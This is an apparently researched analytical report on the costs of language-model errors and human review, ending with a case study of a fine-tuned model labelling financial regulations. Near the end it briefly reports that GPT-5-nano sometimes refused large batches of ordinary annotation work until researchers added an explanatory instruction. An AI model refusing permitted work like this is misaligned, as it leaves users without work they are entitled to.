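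A doctor who reviews each diagnosis will catch some errors, which lowers the average price of an error. Suppose the doctor catches 90% of them and spends $10 worth of time correcting each one. P is then 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $333, or about $42, and two extra errors a year would still cancel the saving.

The saving may not exist. Bayeshi and colleagues report that one A100 processor handles 1.3 to 1.5 million tokens an hour and that each case uses 24,000 tokens, so the processor can handle 54 to 63 cases an hour. For a case to cost 0.72 cents, the processor would have to cost 39 to 45 cents an hour. That might be right for a processor the clinic owns and keeps busy for years, but Sarı's median rent for an A100 is $1.94 an hour. At that rent, each case costs at least 3.1 cents, more than twice the Gemini fee, even if the processor is never idle. A clinic with 10,000 cases a year would use it about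 2% of the time.

The argument for the small model therefore depends on accuracy. On 915 difficult published cases, the system chose the right diagnosis 60.1% of the time, compared with 50.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51.0% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Gemini completed only about half of the cases. A nine-point lead means about 900 fewer errors in 10,000 cases. At $333 per error, that would save about $300,000, making the run cost negligible by comparison.

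However, the comparison gave the small model five stages and a literature search, and the large models a single prompt. With a single prompt of its own, the small model was right 24.0% of the time, less than half as often as Claude. Bayeshi and colleagues leave running a large model through the same five stages to future work. McCammon's results suggest that giving both models the same help might shrink the gap but leave the large model ahead. When ordinary search software first narrowed the transcript to a few likely passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite went from 41% right to 90%, and GPT-5 from 96% to 100%.

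Bayeshi and colleagues also tested their system on ten cases that GPT-5.2 got wrong and ten that it got right. The system solved eight of the first group and all of the second. At those rates, it would solve at least 80% of the full set, but it solved 60%. The 20 cases are too few, and too favourable, to show that the small model corrects a large model's errors.

### When errors cost cents

The cost comparison reverses when an error does little harm. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested models on identifying the meaning of a word in a sentence, for instance whether "bank" means a place that holds money or the edge of a river. Dictionary makers and developers of language-learning software need such labels for billions of words.

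| Model | Accuracy | Cost per million words labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 85.6% | $8.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 92.4% | $35.40 |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 95.6% | $10,700 |

GPT-5.5 makes 32,000 fewer errors per million words than Gemma and costs about $10,665 more, so P\* is 33 cents. Few individual labels in a large dictionary project are worth that much. Gemma makes 68,000 fewer errors per million words than Qwen3.6 and costs $26.60 more, or about 0.04 cents per error avoided. Gemma is therefore the best of the three at any price of error between 0.04 and 33 cents. For a billion words it costs about $35,000, compared with $10.7 million for GPT-5.5. For a one-off test of 3,000 words, GPT-5.5 costs only about $32 more than Gemma, so its greater accuracy makes it the obvious choice.

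None of these three models was specialised for the task, so the saving again comes from choosing a smaller general model. Fine-tuning Gemma could reduce its errors further, but at 1 cent an error, halving them would save only $380 per million words. A set of 4,000 labels at 30 cents each would pay for itself after about 3 million words, which a dictionary project could feasibly process but a small study would not.

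A model that fails completely at one kind of request is unsuitable for it, even if each error costs little. *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) ran a small model over the rows of a database of cars to answer queries that ordinary database software cannot. Five runs of the whole set of queries cost 38 cents, against $44.60 to $92.82 for four other systems. On one query every system scored 0.99 or 1.00, and the small model cost 5 cents while the others cost between $6.70 and $12.05. On another, the small model scored zero while three of the others scored 1.00, one of them for 5 cents. An average over all the queries would hide that failure, so an organisation with several kinds of request should calculate P\* for each kind separately.

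## Counting human review time

Once an organisation has put a price on errors, it can work out how much time people should spend looking for them. This review time is often the largest cost. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends two minutes on an output, the review costs $2. The example job of 8,000 input and 500 output tokens cost 5.25 cents on Claude Opus 5, so review costs nearly forty times as much as the model. An organisation that now reviews every output would save more by skipping three in every hundred than by getting the model for free.

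### Measuring R, s and k

An organisation can estimate R, the cost of reading one output, from the times its review software logs when a reviewer opens and releases each output. It takes the mean time between the two for outputs released unchanged and multiplies it by the reviewer's hourly cost. Any extra time spent on corrected outputs counts towards W, the cost of a correction. The mean is used because a few slow cases can take up much of a reviewer's week, and the median hides them. The same log gives the review share s, the number of outputs people opened divided by the number the model produced.

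The catch rate k is harder to measure because nobody sees the errors that escape, but a second check can estimate it. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 letters in a month and reviewers correct 250 of them. A second person then rechecks a random 1,000 of the letters that went out and finds 25 wrong. About 250 errors escaped, so the model made about 500 and k is 0.5. Because the second check found only 25 errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.6. The second person will also miss some errors, so the estimate of k will be too high.

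Planting known errors gives a direct count of how many a reviewer catches. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran them through AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. An organisation can test its own staff the same way by adding altered outputs to the review queue and removing them before release. With 100 planted errors, a score of 71 has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones, and Litvak did not count false alarms.

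### The GDPval calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, calculates how much of a model's apparent saving remains after human review. The researchers collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations and gave the same tasks to AI models. Other professionals then compared the results without being told which were produced by humans. The 220 tasks that OpenAI published take an expert 404 minutes each on average, which costs $361 at median wages. Graders took 109 minutes, or $86, to judge a piece of work.

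Suppose an expert asks the model once, reviews the draft, and does the whole task by hand if the draft falls short. The expected time, with everything in minutes, is:

**time with one try = M + R + (1 − w) × H**

The total time per task is M + R + (1 − w)H, where M is the time the model takes, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would need alone, and w is the win rate, the share of drafts that graders rated better than the expert's own work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. With a review time of 109 minutes and an expert time of 404 minutes, the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as the expert working alone.

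The expert can also keep asking. Each attempt costs M + R, and another attempt follows only if all the earlier ones failed. With up to n attempts before the expert gives up, the expected time is:

**time with n tries = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] ÷ w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H**

As n grows, this approaches (M + R) ÷ w. For GPT-5, the limit is 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. The fees in the table are calculated from the ratios of expert cost to model cost that Patwardhan and colleagues report.

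| Model | Win rate | Fee per task | Speed-up, one try | Speed-up, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

A model saves time only if its win rate exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o's win rate was well below that, so an expert who used it would have taken longer than one who worked alone, and an expert who kept retrying the model would have taken more than twice as long.

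GPT-5 cost 48 cents more per task than o4-mini, but its higher win rate saved about $36 of expert time, so the difference in fees hardly matters. To be worth choosing for work like this, a small specialised model has to win more often or produce drafts that people can check faster.

Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert reads every draft and recognises every bad one, so s and k are both 1 in the cost formula. They also assume that each new attempt has the same chance of success. This overstates the chance of success on tasks a model gets wrong every time and, as they point out, understates it when the expert improves the prompt after a failure.

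### The ceiling on time saved

In *Counting the Bandages* (October 2026), Lijo, an independent researcher who also works on AI software, examines the calculation and argues that time saved means little until someone counts the errors the faster work let through. The title refers to Frank Gilbreth, an efficiency engineer who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

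Review takes 109 of the expert's 404 minutes, or 27%, so even a perfect model that answered instantly could make the work only about 3.7 times faster (404 ÷ 109). Including GPT-5's drafting time lowers this maximum to 3.56. OpenAI's announcement put the speed-up at roughly 100 times, but it counted only the model's own time. Newer models should win far more often than GPT-5 did, but that does not raise the maximum. At a win rate of 80%, the one-try speed-up would be only about 2.1.

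GPT-5's true speed-up is between 1.12 and 3.56, depending on what it takes to fix a failed draft. The lower figure assumes that the expert starts from scratch whenever a draft fails, which is probably too pessimistic. OpenAI had a second group of experts review GPT-5's losing drafts. They rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic, and their most common verdict was that the draft was acceptable but weaker than the human version. If only the bad and catastrophic drafts needed redoing, that would be at most 18% of all drafts, and the speed-up would be about 2.2.

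The larger gap is that nobody measured the errors that got past review. The experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Those make up at most 1.8% of all drafts. If reviewers missed half of them, one would get through in about every 110 tasks. The one-try method saves $54 a task, so an average loss of about $5,900 from each missed catastrophic draft would cancel the saving.

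Lijo turns this into a general test, the break-even defect cost:

**break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task**

A tool that saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to fix. Lijo applied this test to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a problem that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but made 24.5 more errors per hundred tasks, so the tool helped only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix, which is not much longer than the task itself.

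### Logged times and impressions

OpenAI timed the GDPval graders with software, but the 404 minutes in its calculation came from the estimates of the experts who wrote the tasks. Other professionals then checked those estimates. A trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, suggests how inaccurate such estimates can be.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 experienced programmers to do 246 real tasks on software projects they already knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. By their logged times, the work took 19% longer with AI. For work that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they took 119 minutes and believed they had taken 80. If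 reviewers misjudged their reading time by the same proportion, an estimate of two minutes would mean about three, and R would be $3 instead of $2.

METR's 19% estimate is less certain than its fame suggests, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method better suited to so few people and got an interval that just includes zero. In the same data, total hours were 24% higher with AI. The total rose by more than 19% because that figure describes a typical task, and times with AI varied more widely.

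The tools have since improved. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025.

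In a later survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers reported a median threefold increase in their speed. METR staff, who knew about the first trial, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. Medicine shows a similar gap between reported and measured gains. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that doctors who used AI-drafted replies to patients often felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent and almost every draft needed editing. Reviewers asked whether a new model has made their work quicker will probably say yes, so an organisation should check their answers against the log.

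### Which outputs to read

An expert with a seven-hour task can read every draft, but an organisation with thousands of documents a month may have to choose. Let p be the chance that a particular output is wrong, and d the detection rate, meaning the share of errors that a reader notices in the outputs they read. If nobody reads the output, it costs pL on average, where L is the cost of an escaped error. If someone reads it, it costs R + p[dW + (1 − d)L]. Reading is worthwhile when:

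**p × d × (L − W) > R**

In the letter-sorting example, R is 30 cents, W is $2 and L is $18. If readers notice every error, an output is worth reading when its chance of being wrong is above 1.9%. If they notice half, the threshold rises to 3.75%. The table compares five policies for a model that gets 5% of letters wrong.

| Policy | Catch rate k | Reading | Errors | Total per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
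| Read nothing | 0 | 0 | 90 cents | 90 cents |
| Read a random fifth, notice every error | 0.2 | 6 cents | 74 cents | 80 cents |
| Read the most doubtful fifth, which holds half the errors, and notice every one | 0.5 | 6 cents | 50 cents | 56 cents |
| Read everything, notice half the errors | 0.5 | 30 cents | 50 cents | 80 cents |
| Read everything, notice every error | 1 | 30 cents | 10 cents | 40 cents |

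Reading every letter carefully costs the least here, but a reader who notices only half the errors is worth no more than one who reads a random fifth of the letters and notices every error in it. The ranking also depends on R. If reading a letter took two minutes at $60 an hour, reading them all would cost $2 per letter and prevent at most 80 cents of damage per letter.

The detection rate depends on how long the reader looks. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/t), and t is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If costs are also in minutes, the best reading time for a model with error rate e is:

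**V = t × ln(e ÷ e₀), where e₀ = t ÷ (L − W)**

Checking an output is not worth the time if the model's error rate is below e₀, which is 0.85% when t is 5 minutes, W is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes. It is worth spending about 12 minutes checking each output from a model that is wrong 10% of the time, and about 9 minutes if the model is wrong 5% of the time. At $60 an hour, halving the error rate saves about $3.50 of checking time per output, far more than the fee for any model in the price list.

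Until a language model is accurate enough to leave unchecked, a reviewer who follows the formula lets errors through at the rate e₀, so a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate. Establishing that an error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 checked outputs without a mistake. Lijo tested parts of this theory on AI reviewers but not on people. The AI reviewers did not follow the smooth curve, and in 96% of cases they checked either nothing or everything.

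#### Suspicion and usefulness

By the reading rule, a reviewer with limited time should start with the outputs with the highest p × d × (L − W) ÷ R, which are not always the most suspicious. A very suspicious answer may take an hour to sort out, while a less suspicious one may contain a wrong number that the reviewer can correct from the source in seconds.

In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of choosing which answers to review, using 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. The first ranked answers by suspicion alone. The second multiplied suspicion by how easily a reader could fix the error and how much it mattered. Reviewing the top fifth of either ranking found about the same number of errors, but 88% of all the wrong answers stayed uncorrected with the first ranking and 72% with the second.

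No one reviewed the answers by hand in this test. Software decided which errors were fixable, using rules related to those behind the ranking, and real queues seldom contain 50% errors. The fuller ranking also left more of the serious errors in place. It caught nearly all the wrong numbers but none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding. An organisation that ranks its queue this way should give L substantial weight, or reviewers will spend their time on errors that are easy to fix but not serious.

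#### The cost of false alarms

When a model flags items for review, reviewers spend time on its false alarms as well as its correct flags. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report*, used models to check 1,000 hospital radiology reports for mistakes and assumed that a doctor's reading of each flagged report cost $3. They compared one long prompt, a version in which a small general model first removed irrelevant text, and a version that added a separate step to filter out false alarms.

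| Version | Real errors among flagged reports | Model fees | Total per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 6.3% | $9.72 | $585.66 |
| Text stripped first | 7.9% | $6.85 | $498.79 |
| False alarms weeded out | 15.9% | $5.58 | $269.52 |

The number of flagged reports fell from 192 to 88, while the number of real errors found stayed between 12 and 14. The cost of finding one error therefore fell from about $49 to $19, almost entirely because doctors spent less time on review.

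Kim and colleagues also ran the third version with o4-mini instead of the more powerful o3. Only 8.1% of o4-mini's flags were real errors, which implies about 148 flagged reports instead of 88. Reading the 60 extra reports would cost $180, while the entire model bill with o3 was $5.58, so o4-mini would have cost more overall even if it were free to run. The study does not give a catch rate, because nobody read the unflagged reports.

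Ordinary software can do some of the checking where the right answer follows fixed rules. *DATUM* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that recalculates the distances, directions and opening times in a model's answers to map questions. It reached a verdict on 87% of 585 questions and gave a reason for each one it left undecided, so a person could concentrate on the remaining 13%. It was much better at identifying wrong conclusions than language models acting as judges, with an F1 of 0.95 against 0.44 to 0.81. A similar check on an invoice could add up the lines and compare the supplier's account number with the one on file.

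A second language model is a more general checker, but it adds cost and time. Lijo had Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general model, draft 20 short financial briefs and the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 check them against company filings. Sonnet checked every line and found nothing to correct. The pair cost 2.2 times as much as Sonnet working alone and took 3.2 times as long.

### Confidence scores from fine-tuned models

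To read the most doubtful fifth, an organisation needs a way to identify it. A fine-tuned classifier gives a probability with each answer, which an organisation that hosts the model can read. If low probabilities identify the errors well, the specialised model reduces the share of answers that need review, even when it is no more accurate than the general one. In the letter-sorting table, reading a well-chosen fifth instead of a random fifth saves 24 cents a letter, nearly three times the price of using GPT-6.2 Astra for the example job.

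There is little published evidence on how well this works for fine-tuned small models. The closest is Brom and Weigang's simulation with the small classifier Laya. Once the questions shifted, Laya's confidence threshold needed regular resetting, and people had to read a large share of the questions. The simulation provides little evidence about tasks where the questions stay similar, and the scores may remain reliable there.

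General models with similar accuracy can differ in their confidence scores, and so in how much human review they need. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data labelling and model evaluation. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was, and a review policy determined which cases went to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To guarantee 76% accuracy overall, a clinician had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At $2 a review, that difference comes to 19 cents a case, and a clinician's time costs more than $2 a review.

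Both shares are much higher than simple arithmetic would give. A perfect reviewer who read a random 12% of GPT-5.4's cases would raise the average accuracy to 76%. Chatrath and colleagues' method requires more review because a separate set of cases must also support the target statistically. An organisation that must promise a regulator or client a minimum accuracy should expect to pay for the same extra review.

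An organisation can test how well its model's confidence scores identify errors at no extra labelling cost, using the cases it already labelled to compare error rates. It sorts the cases by confidence and counts how many errors fall in the least confident fifth. Among 2,200 cases with a 5% error rate, there are about 110 errors. If 22 of them are in that fifth, the scores are no better than chance at identifying errors. If 55 are, reviewing that fifth of the outputs can catch half the errors, provided that the reviewers notice them.

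### What reviewers miss

Reviewers notice fewer errors than they think. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote computer code. Sometimes the code was correct, sometimes it visibly failed, and sometimes it contained a silent defect, one that passed all the automatic checks. People readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem. In earlier interviews, regular AI users told the researchers that they checked less once a tool had proved reliable. Most paperwork errors are also silent, since a misfiled letter looks much like a correctly filed one.

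Seeing the model's answer first can also make the reviewer more likely to agree with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions were fake, and 12 of the 40 in the main part of the test were wrong, so the figures do not describe any real product. They do suggest a simple precaution for high-stakes work, which is to have the reviewer decide before seeing the model's answer. This raises R, because the reviewer has to do the task and not just approve the answer.

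Human review works better in some settings. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a catch rate of about 0.88. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would cost $4.50 at $60 an hour and more at a doctor's pay. The paper also warns that omissions are hard to catch, as Litvak found with AI reviewers.

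Errors were common in those speech-recognition notes, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When one image in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, and they missed fewer as the share rose. When seven students voted on each image at the 10% level, the majority missed even more than a single student did, because most of them were biased in the same direction.

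This means that the catch rate may fall as the model improves. Suppose readers check every output and notice 75% of the errors when a model is wrong 10% of the time, but only 50% when it is wrong 5% of the time. In both cases, 2.5% of outputs go out with an unnoticed error. The better model reduces the cost of corrections, but customers see as many mistakes. The students were not checking a model's work, and many models now have error rates below 10%, so the size of the effect in paperwork is unknown. The direction of the effect matches Lijo's theory, in which a sensible reader also lets errors through at a constant rate.

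Reviewers may miss more errors when they trust the drafts. In another of Lijo's experiments with AI reviewers, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. Reviewers who knew this checked all nine figures in each draft and let no errors through. Reviewers told the rate was 3% checked about two of the nine and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made almost no difference.

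Epping and colleagues tested ways to reduce misses on an online platform where people label medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, a medical labelling company. The platform mixes images with known answers into the queue and tells people at once whether they labelled them correctly. When half of these known images were cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images, 20% of which were cancerous. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses, and correcting the pooled probabilities with a simple formula reduced them further. An organisation that plants errors to measure k can also use them to keep its reviewers alert. If one letter in twenty in the queue is planted and each letter costs 30 cents to read, the planted letters add about 1.5 cents to the cost of each real one.

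## A full comparison on anti-money-laundering rules

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop's white paper of September 2025 gives measured accuracy, run costs and estimated review times for a real job, labelling pages of financial regulation so that people can find the rules that apply to them. These figures provide values for most of the terms in the cost formula.

### The test and who ran it

The specialised model belongs to RegGenome, a University of Cambridge spin-out that turns regulations into structured data and sells it to regulators and financial firms. Ashton-Lelliott is the company's senior data scientist, and Wardrop co-founded it. The white paper introduces Wardrop as a Cambridge professor and founder of the Regulatory Genome Project, a research initiative at the university's business school. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Robert Wardrop, alternative finance pioneer and MBA lecturer*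 (2024) described him as the company's chief executive, and Endole's *Regulatory Genome Development Ltd*, a company record from late 2025, still lists him as a director. The university also has a stake, since its commercial arm joined RegGenome's $6 million funding round, according to Cambridge Enterprise's *Cambridge spin-out raises $6m seed round for transformative regulatory data structures* (2022).

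RegGenome's analysts label each page of a regulation with the subjects it covers. Their scheme for anti-money-laundering rules has 19 broad categories, divided into 164 detailed labels. One label, for example, covers an authority's power to obtain information about people under sanctions. The test used 713 pages from around the world that were not in the training data. The analysts had given these pages 1,288 detailed labels in total.

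RegGenome made the specialised model by fine-tuning Mistral 3 Instruct, a free model with 24 billion parameters, on pages its analysts had labelled. The model ran at 4 bits on one A100 processor. The main comparison was with six large general models, all rented: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok-4. Every model received the same prompt, made up of instructions, the 164 labels with their definitions, and the page. The prompt was 7,000 to 9,000 tokens long, and the answer was 20 to 100.

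### Accuracy and fees

The main score is again F1, the combination of precision and recall. On one sample page, about a governor's power to demand documents, the analysts attached two labels, one for information and one for investigation. Suppose a model chose the information label and a wrong one, for injunctions. Half of its labels are right, so its precision is 0.5, and it found half of the analysts' labels, so its recall is 0.5. The formula is:

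**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

Here F1 is 0.5. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop calculated F1 for each label across all the pages, then averaged the results, giving more weight to common labels. The last column of the table is about stability and is explained below.

| Model | F1, 164 labels | F1, 19 categories | Cost per run | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised model | 0.58 | 0.79 | $0.20 | under 0.001 |
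| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.69 | $16.00 | 0.051 |
| Grok-4 | 0.41 | 0.69 | $52.89 | 0.088 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.40 | 0.65 | $6.40 | 0.043 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.39 | 0.65 | $94.45 | 0.086 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.34 | 0.64 | $18.53 | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | $15.54 | 0.170 |
| Mistral 3 Instruct, before fine-tuning | 0.31 | 0.59 | $0.26 | under 0.001 |

The specialised model cost an eightieth as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate of the rented models, and scored 16 points higher. Among the rented models, a higher price did not reliably mean higher accuracy. Opus 4.1 cost nearly six times as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored within two points of Pro at 40% of the cost.

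About three-quarters of the improvement from 0.31 to 0.58 came from training on this particular set of labels. RegGenome also built a "unified" model, trained on its other labelling schemes but not on this one, which scored 0.38. That was better than the 0.31 of the model it started from but below both Gemini models. Improvement also depended on having examples of the exact task for the medical and financial models that lost to general ones.

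An F1 of 0.58 still leaves many errors to correct. A sample report on the specialised model gives an overall precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.58, which implies that the model attached about 750 right labels and 440 wrong ones, and missed about 540. That is 1.4 mistakes a page, so an organisation that needs accurate labels must have someone check every page.

The researchers repeated the test on cryptocurrency rules, a newer field with 190 detailed labels. The specialised model scored 0.50, and they report a 72% advantage over the general models. That figure is relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.29. The advantage is 61% over Grok-4, the best of the rented models at 0.31. The lead over the best rented model grew only from 0.16 in the earlier test to 0.19.

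### Stability over five runs

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop ran every model five times on the same pages, with randomness turned down as far as each provider allowed. They compared the 164 label scores from each pair of runs using cosine distance, which is zero when a model is good and bad at the same labels in both runs and rises as the pattern shifts. The specialised model stayed below 0.001, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.051 and GPT-5 reached 0.170.

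The researchers conclude from this that rented models give different answers to identical questions up to 100 times as often. But the measure tracks scores rather than counting changed answers, and with an average of only eight examples per label, one changed answer can move a label's score by several points.

Renting does not seem to be the main cause of the instability either. Claude Sonnet 4, which is rented, was as stable as the specialised model on the anti-money-laundering pages, but less stable on cryptocurrency (0.023). Qwen 3, which the researchers hosted themselves, scored under 0.001 without reasoning and 0.028 with it, which suggests reasoning accounts for much of the variation. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, attributes the instability to model size and recommends models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for regulated work.

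Stability does not lower the error rate, because a stable model can make the same mistake every time. It is worth paying for when someone must reproduce a result, such as when an auditor asks for it. Storing the original answers meets part of that need at almost no cost.

### Where the saving comes from

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop asked RegGenome's annotation team how long it would take to label the 713 pages by hand and to correct each model's output. The table uses the midpoint of each estimated range and an assumed analyst cost of $60 an hour.

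| Method | Analyst time | Cost of time | Model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 30–36 hours | $1,980 | none | $1,980 |
| Correcting Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24–27 hours | $1,530 | $16.00 | $1,546 |
| Correcting the specialised model | 18–21 hours | $1,170 | $0.20 | $1,170 |

The specialised model saves $376 compared with Gemini. Its greater accuracy saves six hours of analyst time, worth $360, or 96% of the total, and its cheaper run saves the other $15.80. The eightyfold difference in run cost, which features prominently in the paper's summary, therefore hardly affects the total cost. Even if Google had charged nothing for Gemini, the specialised model would still have been much cheaper.

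The paper reports time savings of about 10% with Gemini and 40% with the specialised model. The Gemini figure is too low because it counts the five hours Gemini took to process the pages as analyst time. Compared with labelling by hand, Gemini saves about 23% if only analyst time is counted and about 8% if the five hours are added. An analyst would not have to wait for Gemini even if it processed one page at a time, because it took 25 seconds a page and an analyst needs about two minutes to check one. Sending many pages at once would finish the processing much sooner.

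The hours are less certain than the fees. Nobody timed the work, and the estimates came from employees of the company whose model came out ahead. In METR's trial, programmers misjudged whether AI had made them faster even when they had just finished their tasks. If the true difference were three hours instead of six, the saving in analyst time would halve to $180, which is still more than eleven times the saving in fees.

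The estimates also leave little time for reading. Labelling a page by hand takes 2.8 minutes, and reading the sample page of about 640 words once takes 2.6 minutes at 250 words a minute. Checking the specialised model's labels takes only 1.6 minutes a page, so the analyst must be skimming, and omissions are hard to catch even in a careful review. The specialised model missed about 540 labels, and the researchers did not measure how many of them a reviewer would find. Some of the time saved may therefore come from missing more labels, which would shift part of the cost to the users of the data.

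### When the run cost matters

The 20-cent figure covers just over three minutes of processor time, which implies a rent of nearly $4 an hour. Leaving the processor on all day costs about $95, however few pages it handles. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 2.2 cents a page, so renting the processor all day becomes cheaper at a little over 4,000 pages. At $1.94 an hour, the median rent for an A100 in Sarı's index, the threshold falls to about 2,100 pages. If the pages can wait, an organisation can rent the processor for a single hour, and the threshold is then under 200 pages.

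Processor costs matter little if people check every page. At 4,000 pages a day, analysts would spend about 109 hours correcting the specialised model's labels, which would cost more than $6,500. The total processor bill is less than 2% of that.

The cost of running a model does matter for RegGenome's archive. Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop estimate that labelling all of it once with Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a single scheme, would cost around $540,000, which works out to about 24 million pages at 2.2 cents each. A single processor at the speed they report, 250,000 pages a day, would take a little over three months and cost about $9,000. Checking every page at 1.6 minutes each would cost nearly $40 million, so the company would presumably publish most of the labels unchecked.

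Even then, the gain in accuracy could be worth more than the saving in fees. If each model attached as many labels as the analysts did, the specialised model would make about 0.6 fewer labelling mistakes per page than Gemini. It also saves 2.2 cents a page in fees, so the gain in accuracy is worth more than the saving once a wrong or missing label costs about 4 cents. A customer who overlooks a legal obligation would lose far more than that, though most labels on most pages will never affect anyone.

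Prices have also changed since the test. At GPT-6 Luna's price and with the same token counts, one page costs about 0.08 cents, or 0.13 cents with 1,000 additional reasoning tokens. The archive would cost between $20,000 and $32,000 before any batch discount. Luna's accuracy on this task is unknown, but its price removes most of the $540,000 advantage that the researchers calculated for hosting.

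Prompt caching could also cut the fee without a change of model. The sample page is about 850 tokens long, so the instructions and definitions must take up roughly 7,000 of the 8,000 tokens in a typical prompt. They come before the page text, as caching requires. At a tenth of the normal price for cached text, input costs fall by nearly four-fifths.

Sending ten pages in each request would save about as much. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) tested this approach on eight commercial models, including GPT-5-nano, which sometimes refused large batches until the researchers added an instruction explaining the task. An organisation with 164 labels and dense legal text would need to check that the model stays accurate when it reads several pages at once.

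### The missing cost of building the model

Ashton-Lelliott and Wardrop write that hosting breaks even "quickly" at high volumes, but they do not say what the model cost to build. They also do not report how many pages RegGenome used for training, what the labels cost or how much staff time the work took. RegGenome employs analysts to label regulations anyway, so it got much of its training data as a by-product of their work, but another organisation would have to pay for that data.

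This rough estimate of the labelling cost uses the hours reported in the white paper. Labelling a page by hand takes 2.8 minutes and costs $2.78. The test pages have 1.8 labels each on average, so collecting an average of 50 examples for each of the 164 labels would take about 4,500 pages and cost about $12,600. The specialised model saves 53 cents a page in review time and fees compared with Gemini, so the savings would cover the labelling cost after about 24,000 pages if analysts check every page. Upkeep and engineering would raise that number. The average of 50 is an assumption, and rare labels would have far fewer examples.

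### The three-step workflow

The white paper describes a three-step workflow to show the practical value of the accuracy gain. A model first decides whether a page is relevant, using the 19 broad categories. A general model then extracts the key sentence, and the first model gives that sentence one of the 164 labels. A document counts as a success only if all three steps succeed. The researchers report that with the specialised model, 18 more documents in every 100 succeed, an increase of 64%.

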